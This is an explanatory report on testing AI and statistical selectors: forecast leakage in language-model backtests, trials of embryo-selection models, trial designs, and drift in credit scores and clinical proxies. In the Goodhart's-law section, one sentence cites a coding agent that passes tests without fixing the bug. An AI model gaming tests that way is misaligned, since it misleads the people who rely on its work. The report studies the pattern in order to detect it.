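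Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions and measured their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed just 48% of the gap in scores between questions from before and after their training cut-offs. On the same questions from late 2024, a DeepSeek model whose training data covered that period scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended that September, scored 0.204.

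A model may forecast earlier questions better than later ones because the outcomes leaked into its training data, or because its background knowledge is more up to date for those questions, which is a legitimate advantage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions settled after the models' cut-offs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, a pattern researchers usually take as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that no one can distinguish leakage from recent knowledge using forecasts and outcomes alone, however many questions a backtest contains.

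Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop at the model's training cut-off, so a sudden drop in accuracy at that date suggests leakage. Another way to detect leakage is to compare the model with a second one that can't have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge ages in the same way. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found a sudden drop for GPT-5.5 and no significant leakage in five other models that had looked suspicious. The tests could have missed effects of about 0.05 to 0.1 on the Brier scale.

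A faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score. Suppose a forecast made without later knowledge gives a 40% chance to an event that then happens, for a squared error of 0.36. If leaked knowledge moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error, so moving it halfway removes three-quarters. The distortion is largest for surprising outcomes, such as an obscure startup becoming a huge success.

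### Masked names, older text and live tests

Hiding names makes it harder for a model to recall what happened. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) reports that hiding them changed 16% of a model's top 20 drug targets and 35% of its top 20 stocks, and that the model had favoured famous names. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could identify 300 successful startup founders from their profiles before and after masking. A model with web search identified 77% before masking and 15% after. For a model without search, the figures were 17% and 1%.

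Masking also removes useful information. It weakened predictions of credit downgrades in *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), although there was little sign of leakage in the unmasked scores. A fall in accuracy after masking therefore doesn't prove that leakage inflated the earlier score.

The date alone can lead a model to use hindsight. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave models monthly economic data with and without the date. For all six 2026-generation models, adding the date made forecasts for crisis months more pessimistic relative to calm ones. When Jia put a false date on the data, the forecasts tended to follow the false date.

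Training only on older text is a cleaner solution. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with annual cut-offs from 2013 to 2024 and used them to rate 61,000 headlines as good or bad for a company's stock. Trading on these ratings gave a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when each year's headlines were rated by the model with the previous year's cut-off, and 3.65 when the 2024 model rated them all. The ratings therefore kept much of their predictive power without hindsight. But these models have only 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and a developer can't use them to test a selector built on a commercial model.

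Live forecasting rules out memorised answers, because nobody knows the outcome when the model makes its prediction. Epoch AI describes one such test, ForecastBench, which continually adds new questions from prediction markets and databases. However, live tests have to wait for outcomes, so a test on five-year loans would take five years.

### YC Bench: a live test with an early proxy

Startup investors wait even longer, with exits (sales of the company or stock market listings) and other major successes taking seven to ten years, according to *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026). The benchmark avoids this wait by scoring forecasts on a proxy available within months. It covers 196 startups that Y Combinator, an American startup investor, funded together in early 2026. Y Combinator presents each group to other investors at a Demo Day about three months after funding it.

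The proxy is a score taken just before Demo Day. For 11 startups with published business figures, it uses weighted measures such as revenue (weight 1), revenue from pilot projects (0.5) and active users (0.4), and adds a large bonus for growth. For the rest, it uses the number of Google results that mention the startup's web address. A startup with both scores gets the higher one.

Benhenda tested a simple forecast that ranks startups by their Google mentions before they applied to Y Combinator. Its top 20 included 14 of the final top 20, compared with about two expected by chance, and six of the 11 startups with business figures, compared with about one expected by chance.

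The first result mainly shows that startups with many Google mentions in autumn still had many the following winter. At most six of the 14 correct picks had business figures, so for at least eight, both the forecast and the final score were counts of mentions. The result of six out of 11 is better evidence that visibility is related to early business success, but the sample is tiny. The business figures came from an investor's published analysis and the startups' own LinkedIn posts, which may favour startups that were already well known. The five that the forecast missed sold to businesses in narrow markets and had little presence on the web, so an investor who relied on the forecast would tend to overlook such companies.

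YC Bench doesn't test whether its score predicts exits, and Benhenda chose the score's weights by judgment. He proposes learning them from earlier groups of startups, which would test the score if those groups were old enough for their exits to be known.

### Faults to look for in a published backtest

- Some outcomes had not matured. VCBench counts a startup as a failure if it has had no major success within eight years, but most of its startups date from 2010 to 2018. When the benchmark appeared in September 2025, those founded in 2018 were not yet eight years old. *Rule Forest* (2025) uses the same definition but stops at startups founded in 2016.
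- The choice set depends on later success. Wang's 56 stocks are today's large companies. Held in equal amounts, they returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, before any selector made a choice.
- The test itself gives away the answer. Paleka and colleagues use the question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, which she would have reached in 2026. A model that knows it is being tested on settled questions in 2025 can work out that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and 10% in another had this fault.
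- The selector searched the web with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found that Google's filter let through major later information for 71% of 393 questions and the answer itself for 41%. In a smaller test, a model had a Brier score of 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with the worst leaks.
- The developers trusted the stated training cut-off. Jia found that models' usable knowledge ended up to eight months before the official date, while Paleka and colleagues found signs that GPT-4o knew about events after its own. A test period should start at least a few months after the cut-off, and the model's release date is safer still.
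- Successes are more common in the test than in reality. In VCBench, 9% of founders succeed, compared with 1.9% in the market, and 29% of GPT-4o's picks were successful. With the same error rates and the real share of successes, only about 7% would be.
- The result comes from a single run. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

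## Designing trials and follow-up studies of a selector

In a randomised trial, some patients receive the new selector's pick even where the old selector would have passed it over. The trial can therefore show outcomes that replaying old records can't, because those records have no outcomes for embryos that nobody transferred.

### Assigning patients to selectors

Researchers randomise which selector chooses the embryo. Picking the embryo itself at random would show only how an average embryo does, and would give many patients a worse embryo than either selector would have chosen.

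Illingworth and colleagues ran their trial of iDAScore at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. The patients were women under 42 with at least two embryos on day 5.

1. An embryologist graded the embryos and recorded a first choice.
2. A web-based system then assigned the patient to the model or to the control group, with 533 women in each.
3. In the control group, the clinic transferred the embryologist's choice and did not run the model.
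4. In the model group, the clinic ran iDAScore and transferred the embryo with the highest score.
5. Patients and their doctors did not learn the group until after the first transfer.

Embryologists chose an embryo before they knew the patient's group, so the group could not influence their choice. According to the trial's registration, ANZCTR's *Evaluation of the role of an artificial intelligence system (iDA)* (2020), the only change for participants would be which embryo was transferred first. In practice, clinics could also freeze extra embryos in the model group if their scores were high enough, and patients there averaged 4.8 frozen embryos, compared with 4.1 in the control group. This difference can't explain the results of the first transfer, but a later comparison of births from the whole batch would mix the effect of ranking with the effect of having more embryos.

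### The iDAScore results

A scan found a heartbeat for 248 women in the model group (46.5%) and 257 in the control group (48.2%). The difference was −1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −7.7 to +4.3. In the model group, 212 women (39.8%) had a live birth, compared with 232 (43.5%) in the control group. The paper gives this difference as −3.9 points, with an interval from −9.9 to +2.2.

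In the model group, about 85% of pregnancies with a heartbeat led to a live birth, compared with 90% in the control group. Training the model on heartbeats could cause such a gap, as explained earlier, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

The model did slightly better than embryologists when the first transfer was fresh (48.1% against 44.5%) and much worse when the clinic had frozen all the embryos first (49.5% against 61.3%). Illingworth and colleagues suggest that the model may tend to select embryos that survive freezing poorly, but they say the result could also be due to chance. The frozen group had only 353 women, too few to tell which explanation is right.

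The model's clear advantage was speed. In a smaller test with 38 patients, choosing an embryo took an average of 21 seconds with iDAScore and 208 seconds without it.

### What a failed non-inferiority test means

The trial had a *non-inferiority* design, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one, by less than a margin fixed in advance. This suits a tool that may be worth adopting for its speed alone. The margin was five points, so the test would succeed only if the whole 95% interval for the difference between the methods (new minus old) was above −5.

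| 95% interval for the difference (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −4 to +3 | Non-inferior |
| −4 to −1 | Non-inferior, but still worse |
| −9 to −1 | Worse, perhaps by more than the margin |
| −7.7 to +4.3 (the iDAScore trial) | Neither non-inferior nor worse |

The trial therefore did not show that iDAScore is inferior. But Dirican's claim that the model group "was not inferior either" is too strong, because the data are compatible with a loss of seven points.

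The iDAScore trial was unlikely to succeed unless the model was better than the embryologists. The planned size of about 500 women per group was based on the assumption that the model would raise the pregnancy rate by five percentage points. If the two selectors were equally good, the trial could succeed only if the model came out at least one point ahead by luck, which had about a 37% chance of happening. Illingworth and colleagues point to the control group's pregnancy rate, which was 48.2% instead of the expected 35.4%. But the higher rate would have raised the required number only from 494 to about 525 women per group, and the trial had 533 per group.

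Expecting a five-point gain was optimistic. In *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection*, a different model picked the successful embryo in 70.1% of 1,681 pairs, each containing one success and one failure, while the 20 embryologists ranged from 64.2% to 68.9%. With a pregnancy rate near 50%, about half of all real pairs would contain two successes or two failures, and the choice would make no difference. That would halve the model's lead of 1.2 to 5.9 points, leaving a gain of roughly 0.6 to 3 points.

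### A trial that passed with a wider margin

The FDA (2026) has published Alife Health's summary of a second large trial, LOTUS, which tested a model the company developed. The trial ran at seven American clinics from 2022 to 2024. In one group, embryologists chose embryos by appearance alone. In the other, they also saw the model's score and could overrule it, which they did for 25 of 133 patients.

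In LOTUS, the clinical pregnancy rate was 72.9% with the model and 68.0% without, a difference of 4.9 points with an interval from −5.7 to +15.6. The trial succeeded because the lower end of that interval was within its ten-point margin. The iDAScore trial used a five-point margin. If the two trials had swapped margins, LOTUS would have failed and the iDAScore trial would have succeeded.

Chang (2026), in *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, describes the two results as divergent and concludes that clinics must judge each product separately. These trials support that advice only weakly, though it may be sensible. Their intervals overlap widely, and chance could easily explain the difference in results. LOTUS also excluded 161 of its 444 participants from the main analysis because it counted only women who had a transfer and at least two suitable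 embryos, and it did not include live birth as an endpoint.

### How agreement dilutes a difference

Illingworth and colleagues could compare the two selectors' choices for 523 women in the model group. Both selectors chose the same embryo for 344 of them (65.8%), so which selector was used could not affect those women's results.

Suppose the model's picks are five points better when it disagrees with the embryologists. They disagree in 34.2% of cases, so the overall gain is 5 × 0.342, or 1.7 points. By the same calculation, the trial's five-point margin was generous, because an overall loss of that size would mean the model's picks were almost 15 points worse in the cases where they disagreed.

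Another study in the FDA summary shows this dilution in real data. Alife grouped 438 embryos with known results into 1,257 simulated patients, and the model and five embryologists each picked one embryo per patient. The model and an embryologist chose different embryos in 2,333 of the 6,285 comparisons (37%). The model's picks in those cases led to 83 more pregnancies than the embryologists' picks, an advantage of 3.6 percentage points in those cases and 1.3 points over all comparisons. This is limited evidence for the model, because each simulated patient combined embryos from different women and many embryos appeared several times.

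The iDAScore paper reports pregnancy rates of 48.3% where the model and the embryologists agreed and 44.7% where they differed. All of these women received the model's pick, so the two rates don't compare the model with embryologists. The trial can't show how the embryologists' picks did when the two differed, because the clinics did not run the model in the control group.

If the researchers had also run the selector in the control group without acting on its picks, they could have compared only the women in each group for whom the two methods picked different embryos. Removing chance differences among women who would have received the same embryo either way would have narrowed the interval for the overall difference from about 6 points either side to about 3.5, without any extra patients. All the embryos grew in time-lapse incubators, so the researchers could still do this if the clinics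 kept the recordings.

### Randomising only the discordant cases

A new trial can go further and leave the other patients out of the randomisation:

1. Run both selectors on every patient's embryos and record both picks.
2. If the picks are the same, transfer that embryo.
3. If they differ, assign the patient at random to one of the two picks.
4. Compare the results of the randomised patients, and multiply the difference by the share of discordant cases to get the overall effect.

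The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected. If the selectors agree in two thirds of cases, the difference among the cases where they disagree is three times the overall difference, so a trial that randomises only those cases needs a ninth as many patients. It has to screen three patients to find each such case, so it screens a third as many patients as a trial that randomises everyone.

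The next table assumes a five-point advantage on discordant picks, pregnancy rates near 50% and a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

| Selectors agree in | Overall gain (points) | Ordinary trial: patients randomised | Discordant cases only: patients randomised | Discordant cases only: patients screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 2.5 | 16,800 | 4,200 | 8,400 |
| Two thirds | 1.7 | 37,800 | 4,200 | 12,600 |
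| 80% | 1.0 | 105,000 | 4,200 | 21,000 |

Even the smaller design needs about four times as many randomised patients as the iDAScore trial had. The advantage could also be less than five points. EMJ's *AI in Embryology Expanding Beyond Embryo Selection* (2026) describes a comparison of more than 10,500 embryos in which those that looked good but had low AI scores still had a pregnancy rate of 42.8%, close to the clinic's overall rate.

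MINDACT, a European breast-cancer trial that published its main results in 2016, is a sound precedent for randomising only discordant cases. It enrolled 6,693 women and estimated each woman's risk of recurrence from clinical features and, separately, from the activity of 70 genes. When the two estimates agreed, doctors followed them. The researchers randomised only the 2,142 women (32%) whose estimates disagreed, to determine which estimate doctors would use when deciding whether to recommend chemotherapy. But MINDACT is a poor guide to sample size, because its main test was whether more than 92% of one group of women who went without chemotherapy would be alive and free of distant spread after five years, rather than a comparison of the randomised groups.

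The design works only if both selectors choose independently. In a trial like LOTUS, where the embryologist sees the model's score, the embryologist would have to record a choice first.

### Separating the selector from the equipment

Clinics often buy a selector together with a new incubator, so a trial that compares the package with the old practice can't show which part made the difference. A trial of time-lapse imaging in the UK and Hong Kong avoided this problem by comparing three groups. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Clinical outcomes among three embryo incubation and selection methods in the study* (2024) gives the results.

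| Culture | Basis for selection | Clinical pregnancy | Live birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, with time-lapse imaging | Scores from the imaging system | 42.2% | 33.7% |
| Undisturbed | Embryologist's standard assessment | 43.4% | 36.6% |
| Standard incubator | Embryologist's standard assessment | 40.9% | 33.0% |

The first two groups differed only in how embryos were selected, so comparing them isolates the selector's effect. Selection by the system's scores did 2.9 points worse than selection by embryologists. Scientific American instead compares the first group with the third and calls the difference negligible, but those groups differed in both embryo culture and selection. None of the differences was statistically significant. With nearly 1,600 participants split into three groups, a confidence interval for the selector's effect would extend about six points either side of the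 estimate.

The Dutch trial in *Clinical outcomes of uninterrupted embryo culture* (2023) used the same three-group design at 15 clinics. Its main outcome was ongoing pregnancy rather than live birth, and neither undisturbed culture nor time-lapse selection improved it. Dirican cites a review of nine time-lapse trials with 2,955 participants that found no evidence of a difference in live births.

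### Hiding the score

Non-selection studies, which hide the score from the people who choose, can show what the score predicts. The largest example here concerns a chromosome test on embryos. Laboratories often interpret results between normal and abnormal as mosaicism, a mixture of normal and abnormal cells. A clinic that sees such a result will tend to transfer that embryo last. Outcomes for such embryos would then come mainly from women who had no better embryo or whose earlier transfers had failed, which would make the embryos look worse than they were.

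Gill, Tao and colleagues, in *Preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy mosaicism reporting lacks clinical predictive value*, avoided this by hiding intermediate results until after the transfer. Their study covered 9,828 single-embryo transfers at American clinics. The live birth rate was 60.0% for embryos with normal results and 53.2% for those with intermediate ones. Most of the gap came from a small group with high-level abnormalities. Rates of miscarriage and problems in newborns were similar for normal and intermediate results.

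Because the results were hidden, the study also shows how little a clinic would gain by using them. About 15% of the transferred embryos had an intermediate result. If every woman who received one had received a normal embryo instead, the overall birth rate would have risen by about one point (15% of 6.8 points). Discarding the embryos with intermediate results would have lost many that had a better than even chance of leading to a birth. An ordinary randomised trial would need about 100,000 women to detect a one-point gain with 90% power.

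Gill and colleagues also found that models with and without the intermediate results had almost the same AUC, 0.552 and 0.555. They conclude that laboratories should not report these results for use in selection. That seems right for embryos with slight abnormalities, but it is less clear for the few with high-level abnormalities, whose odds of a live birth were 39% lower, because a patient with another normal embryo loses little by transferring that one first.

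The method works less well for a model that scores images. An embryologist can't see an embryo's chromosomes, so when the test result is hidden, embryos with good and bad results are about equally likely to be chosen. But the embryologist can see many of the features that an image model uses. Even if the clinic hides the score, it will mostly transfer embryos that the model also scores highly, and there will often be no outcome for the embryos that the model would have chosen and the embryologist didn't. A lender can fill this gap by approving some applicants at random, but a clinic needs a randomised trial.

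### When the model changes before the trial ends

An article published by the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) calls for testing AI models in real use, preferably in a randomised trial. The usual objection is that developers will have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. The iDAScore trial used one version of its model from January 2020 to September 2022. Its results were published in August 2024, more than a year after Lassen and colleagues had described a second version. The Dutch trial, registered in 2015, tested selection on day 3, but Illingworth and colleagues note that most clinics now transfer embryos on day 5 or later. Some clinics already sell the technology, according to *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026).

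Newer trials are also slow. NICS-AI, in Guangzhou, tests a model that combines an embryo's appearance with DNA it has released into its culture fluid. The main outcome is live birth after the first transfer. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial records, the trial was due to enrol the first of 520 patients in April 2026, have its main result in 2030, and finish in March 2032. With 260 patients in each group, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points in the live birth rate. If the model and the embryologists agree in two thirds of cases, the model's picks would have to be about 35 points better in the rest. They might disagree more often because the model uses genetic information that embryologists lack, but the trial still needs a very large effect to succeed.

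Syfrah describes a trial in Brussels that will rank frozen embryos either with iDAScore or by hand and count how many transfers each patient needs to become pregnant. Better ranking can reduce that number even if no patient stops treatment early. Tundra Space's *Prospective Evaluation of the iDAScore Algorithm for Embryo Ranking* lists 1,325 patients and a completion date of October 2029.

Pregnancy accounts for only part of these delays. The iDAScore trial took 32 months to enrol its patients, while a pregnancy lasts about nine. Adding clinics or randomising only discordant cases would shorten the wait. Investigators can also make the results useful for later versions of the selector.

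A trial can test a policy of updating the model instead of one fixed version. It would compare embryologists with the current version of the model, updated under written rules that might require each new version to pass a backtest before the clinic uses it. The result then applies to the way the clinic will really use the model. But an average over several versions can hide a bad one, so the researchers should also report results for each period.

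Several models can be compared with one shared control group of patients whose embryos are ranked by embryologists, and new versions can join as old ones leave. With 2,100 women per group, testing three models in separate trials takes 12,600 women, while sharing a control group reduces this to 8,400. Each model should be compared only with control patients from the same period, because clinics and patients change. The drawback of sharing is that if the control patients happen to do badly, all three models will look better than they are.

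A clinic network can keep measuring a new selector against the old one by permanently randomising a fraction of cases. Suppose the network makes 20,000 first transfers a year, and the two selectors disagree in a third of them. If it uses the old selector's pick in a random tenth of those disagreements, about 670 women a year receive the old pick and 6,000 receive the new one. The confidence interval for the difference in pregnancy rates between these groups is about ±4 percentage points after one year and ±2 after four. If the new picks are five points better, continuing to use some old picks means about 33 fewer pregnancies a year from first transfers, although many of the women affected will still have the better embryo in the freezer.

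Researchers can reuse a trial to evaluate later versions of a selector. Suppose the embryologist and version 1 picked different embryos for 1,000 women, and a trial randomised these women between the two picks. Researchers then run version 2 on the stored recordings. It picks the same embryo as version 1 for 600 of the women, the same embryo as the embryologist for 300, and a third embryo for 100. The 600 provide a randomised comparison of version 2 with the embryologist, and for the 300 there is no difference to measure. The trial has no outcome for version 2's pick in the last 100 women, or in any women outside the randomisation for whom version 2 picks a different embryo from the one the other two picked. Worst-case bounds can cover both groups. The comparison is fair only if the developers did not train version 2 on the trial's results. NICS-AI could be reused this way because its protocol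 includes storing culture fluid from the control group's embryos as well.

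## Detecting proxy drift before the outcomes arrive

A trial shows how well a selector worked with the patients, staff and equipment at the time. Proxy drift can begin afterwards for four main reasons: people or procedures change, the measurement changes, people adapt to the score, or earlier selection changes which cases remain. An evaluator has to rule out false alarms before looking for any of these causes.

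### A weaker correlation without any drift

Suppose a lender's score has a correlation of 0.5 with profit among all applicants. The lender accepts the tenth of applicants with the highest scores, and later finds a correlation of only 0.23 among the loans it made, even though the relationship between score and profit has not changed. The correlation is lower because the accepted applicants' scores differ little, while everything else that affects profit varies almost as much as it does among all applicants. Statisticians call this *restricted range*.

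Let *r* be the correlation among all applicants, and let *u* be the standard deviation of scores among accepted applicants divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter at every score, then:

correlation among the accepted = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

For the top tenth of a normal distribution, *u* is 0.41, which turns 0.5 into 0.23. To correct for restricted range, the lender runs the calculation backwards. With *c* for the correlation among accepted applicants and *U* for 1/*u*, or 2.43:

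correlation among all applicants = *cU* / √(1 − *c*² + *c*²*U*²)

When *c* is 0.23, the correction recovers 0.5. With 400 loans, however, that figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.32 to 0.64. The correction also fails if the lender chose partly on something outside the score, such as a loan officer's impression.

The lender can also check the slope, which is how much expected profit rises with each point of score. Selecting by score weakens the correlation between score and profit, but it doesn't change the slope if the relation is a straight line. If the slope falls by more than chance would explain, something other than this selection has caused the drop.

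### A new laboratory procedure

The survival rate for thawed embryos given earlier came from a comparison of two warming methods. Dirican reports an ongoing pregnancy rate of 60.4% and a miscarriage rate of 4.0% with a new one-step method, compared with 55.4% and 7.6% with the standard one. If the new method caused these differences, an embryo with a given image score is now more likely to start a pregnancy, and a pregnancy is more likely to reach birth. A clinic that kept its old conversion rates would underestimate births at both steps.

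The study looked back at past records, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. But it shows that the most obvious check can miss a change of procedure. Survival after thawing was the same with both methods, so a clinic that monitored only survival would have seen no change.

### Pandemic relief and American credit scores

In 2020 the US government paused payments on federal student loans and had loans that were behind, but not yet in default, reported as up to date. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that the median credit score of borrowers who had been behind in 2019 rose from 501 to 575 in a year. A second programme marked defaulted loans as up to date in late 2022, and the median score of borrowers who had been in default rose from 564 to 608. Both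 programmes changed how loans were reported, but scores also rose because relief payments and forced saving helped people to pay their other debts, which was a real improvement.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, traced the consequences for lenders in *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019*. The average credit score of all consumers rose by about ten points. Lenders did not raise their requirements to match, so the average new cardholder fell from about the 50th percentile of all scores to the 42nd by 2021. About 8% of cards issued in 2016 were at least 90 days behind after four years, while cards issued in 2021 reached that share in just over two years.

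When the CFPB reweighted the newer cards to match the mix of score ranks in 2016–2019, nearly all of the difference disappeared. The scores still ranked borrowers correctly, but a given score now meant more risk. Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble* cites an estimate that cards and personal loans opened in mid-2021 performed like those of borrowers with scores 25 points lower. A lender that monitored only AUC could have missed this change, because AUC measures only ranking. A lender with a fixed cutoff would have taken on more risk without deciding to, and the CFPB could not tell how many lenders knew they were doing so.

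The same shift made subprime car-loan delinquency look worse than it was in one official statistic. Between late 2019 and late 2023, the share of car-loan debt at least 30 days past due rose from 12% to 15.2% among subprime borrowers, defined as those with scores below 620. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, kept every borrower at their 2019 score and got 10.4% for late 2023. Many of the safer subprime borrowers had moved into higher score bands, so those who remained were riskier on average. The rate for all car loans was 3.5% in both calculations.

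Student-loan payments resumed in 2023, but for the first year missed payments on federal loans did not appear in credit files. By the end of that first year, 9.7 million borrowers were behind on more than $250 billion of student debt, according to Liberty Street Economics. Reporting restarted in early 2025. Based on earlier cases, Liberty Street's economists expected a newly reported delinquency to lower scores below 620 by about 87 points and scores of 760 or more by about 171. The Century Foundation, a think tank, found that 76% of borrowers with delinquent student loans had "deep subprime" scores, up from 51% of the same group a year earlier.

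The wider disturbance has been fading. Adams, Barnes and colleagues (2025) found in *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* that the upward shift in scores had begun to reverse and that arrears on cards and car loans had roughly levelled off, although recent car loans were still doing worse than pre-pandemic ones. In the third quarter of 2026, 5% of household debt was in some form of trouble, consistent with conditions before the pandemic, according to New York Fed figures reported by Derby (2026) in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*. Farrington (2026) reports in *New York Fed* that 10.9% of student loan balances were at least 90 days late, but that new serious delinquencies had fallen from 14.26% to 7.72%.

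The scores are still easy to misread, because an average can recover in points before it recovers in rank. The Boston Fed's *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?* notes that new cardholders' average score, in points, was above its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2024, and infers that lenders have reversed any loosening of standards. But in the CFPB's data, which run to mid-2024, new cardholders' average rank was still below its 2014–2019 level.

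### Two forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. People use the law to describe two effects, only one of which is drift.

The statistical form can occur without anyone changing their behaviour. In the lender's example, the top tenth of applicants by score average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the score but only 0.88 on profit, because very high scores are partly luck. The lender can predict this shortfall from its old records, and will be disappointed only if it expected profit to rise as far as the score.

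In strategic proxy drift, those being scored raise their scores without improving the outcome, as when a coding agent learns to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Suppose half of a lender's applicants find a way to add one standard deviation to their scores, perhaps by paying to be listed on a stranger's well-managed credit card, and the lender still accepts the top-scoring tenth.

| | Before | After |
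|---|---|---|
| Correlation among all applicants | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Share of accepted applicants who inflated their score | None | 87% |
| Profit the old records predict (standard deviations above average) | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| Actual profit (standard deviations above average) | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The correlation hardly changes, but the prediction for the accepted applicants is now far too high, because people who game a score cluster at the top of the ranking, where a selector picks.

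Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors who bought American subprime mortgages used a credit score of 620 as an informal cutoff. The economist Benjamin Keys and his colleagues reported in 2010 that loans just above 620 defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than loans just below it, although a higher score should mean less risk. They argued that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when the score alone made a loan easy to sell. Other economists attribute the pattern to the lenders' own approval rules rather than to investors' demand. Under either explanation, lenders checked borrowers less carefully above 620, so the relationship between score and default risk differed on each side of the cutoff.

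### An embryo score after chromosome screening

Some clinics test a few cells from each embryo and exclude embryos with an abnormal number of chromosomes before choosing among the rest. *The higher the score, the better the clinical outcome* (2022) covered 1,952 single-embryo transfers. An automatic score from time-lapse images was associated with live birth in treatments without the chromosome test, but was not significantly associated with it in treatments that included the test.

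A study may find no association simply because it has too few cases. *External validation of a fully automated evaluation tool* (Bori, Toschi and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence from a clinic in Valencia, using the second version of iDAScore. Among patients using their own eggs without chromosome screening, each extra point on the scale of 1 to 9.9 was associated with 27% higher odds of a live birth (95% interval 21% to 33%). After screening, the figure was 5% (0% to 10%).

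The likely reason is that the score partly reflects whether an embryo is chromosomally normal. In Valencia, normal embryos had an average score of 6.3 and abnormal ones 5.1. Suppose 70% of high-scoring embryos and 40% of low-scoring ones are normal, and that a normal embryo has a 55% chance of leading to a birth whatever its score, while an abnormal one has none. Without screening, high-scoring embryos lead to a birth 38.5% of the time and low-scoring ones 22%. If the clinic transfers only embryos that screen as normal, both rates are 55%. The score still separates normal from abnormal embryos as well as before, but it no longer helps the clinic choose because screening has already removed the abnormal ones.

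The correction for restricted range would not reveal this, because it relies on the spread of scores, which hardly differed between normal embryos (a standard deviation of 2.5) and abnormal ones (2.6). The filter removed differences in an underlying cause of success rather than in the score. The lender's alarm was false because its score is still as useful as before for choosing among all applicants, but the clinic's score has become less useful for the choice the clinic now makes.

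Bori and colleagues suggest another explanation. In the screened group, the laboratory had opened each embryo's outer shell with a laser on day 3, and the model had not learned from embryos treated that way. This may have contributed, but embryologists knew about the laser and their grades lost predictive power too. For patients up to the age of 40 using their own eggs, the AUC of the embryologists' grades for live birth was between 0.65 and 0.71. It was 0.59 after screening. The iDAScore figures were 0.65 to 0.72 and 0.56. (The statistical models behind these AUCs could also use facts such as the patient's age, so the falls may not be due to the embryo assessments alone.)

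Other clinics found that the first version of iDAScore kept some predictive value among embryos that had passed chromosomal screening. *Towards Automation in IVF* reports an AUC of 0.66 for live birth across 808 transfers of chromosomally normal embryos, which embryologists had chosen without seeing the score. *Associations between the artificial intelligence scoring system and live birth outcomes* found that the score was associated with live birth in 482 transfers of screened embryos. Neither study included unscreened transfers, so neither shows how much predictive power the score had lost. A clinic that introduces screening should measure the score's predictive power again among its own screened embryos.

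### How long it takes to notice

Suppose a clinic makes 200 transfers a month and its live birth rate falls from 35% to 30%. To detect the fall with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the clinic needs about 700 outcomes, even if it knows the old rate exactly. It makes those transfers in three and a half months, then waits nine months for the last births. By then it has made about 2,500 transfers, which will lead to about 125 fewer births than at the old rate.

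The clinic can often find the problem sooner by testing each stage separately. Suppose 43.75% of transfers used to lead to a pregnancy visible on a scan six weeks later, and 80% of those pregnancies reached birth, giving the old birth rate of 35%. The fall to 30% could come from a drop in the share of transfers that lead to pregnancy or in the share of pregnancies that reach birth.

| What has changed | What the clinic tests | Outcomes needed | Transfers made by then |
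|---|---|---|---|
| Either stage | Births per transfer | 700 transfers | 2,500 |
| Fewer pregnancies (37.5%) | Pregnancies per transfer | 490 transfers | 760 |
| Fewer pregnancies reach birth (68.6%) | Births per pregnancy | 106 pregnancies | 2,040 |

The clinic can detect a fall in implantation from the scans after about 760 transfers. The scans don't show a rise in failed pregnancies, so the clinic will have made about 2,040 transfers before it has enough births to detect one. Another check at 12 weeks of pregnancy would shorten that wait, because most miscarriages happen before then.

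*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a mental-health classifier monitored without such intermediate outcomes. The share of its flags that were correct fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the checks on the input data gave a reliable warning. A check on the true outcomes detected the fall quickly when they were available immediately, and several steps late when they took a week. When they took a month, the check never raised an alarm, but this was nearly inevitable because the simulation covered only about 33 days.

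### A monitoring scheme

No single check covers all four causes of drift, so a clinic or lender needs several. The table lists five parts of a scheme and the problems each can miss.

| Part | Earliest warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Same day | New procedures, and people who adapt while their data still look normal |
| A chain of intermediate outcomes | Weeks | Changes after the latest stage observed, and measurement changes that affect two stages together |
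| A small group chosen without the score | Weeks | New procedures that affect both groups equally, and small effects of any kind |
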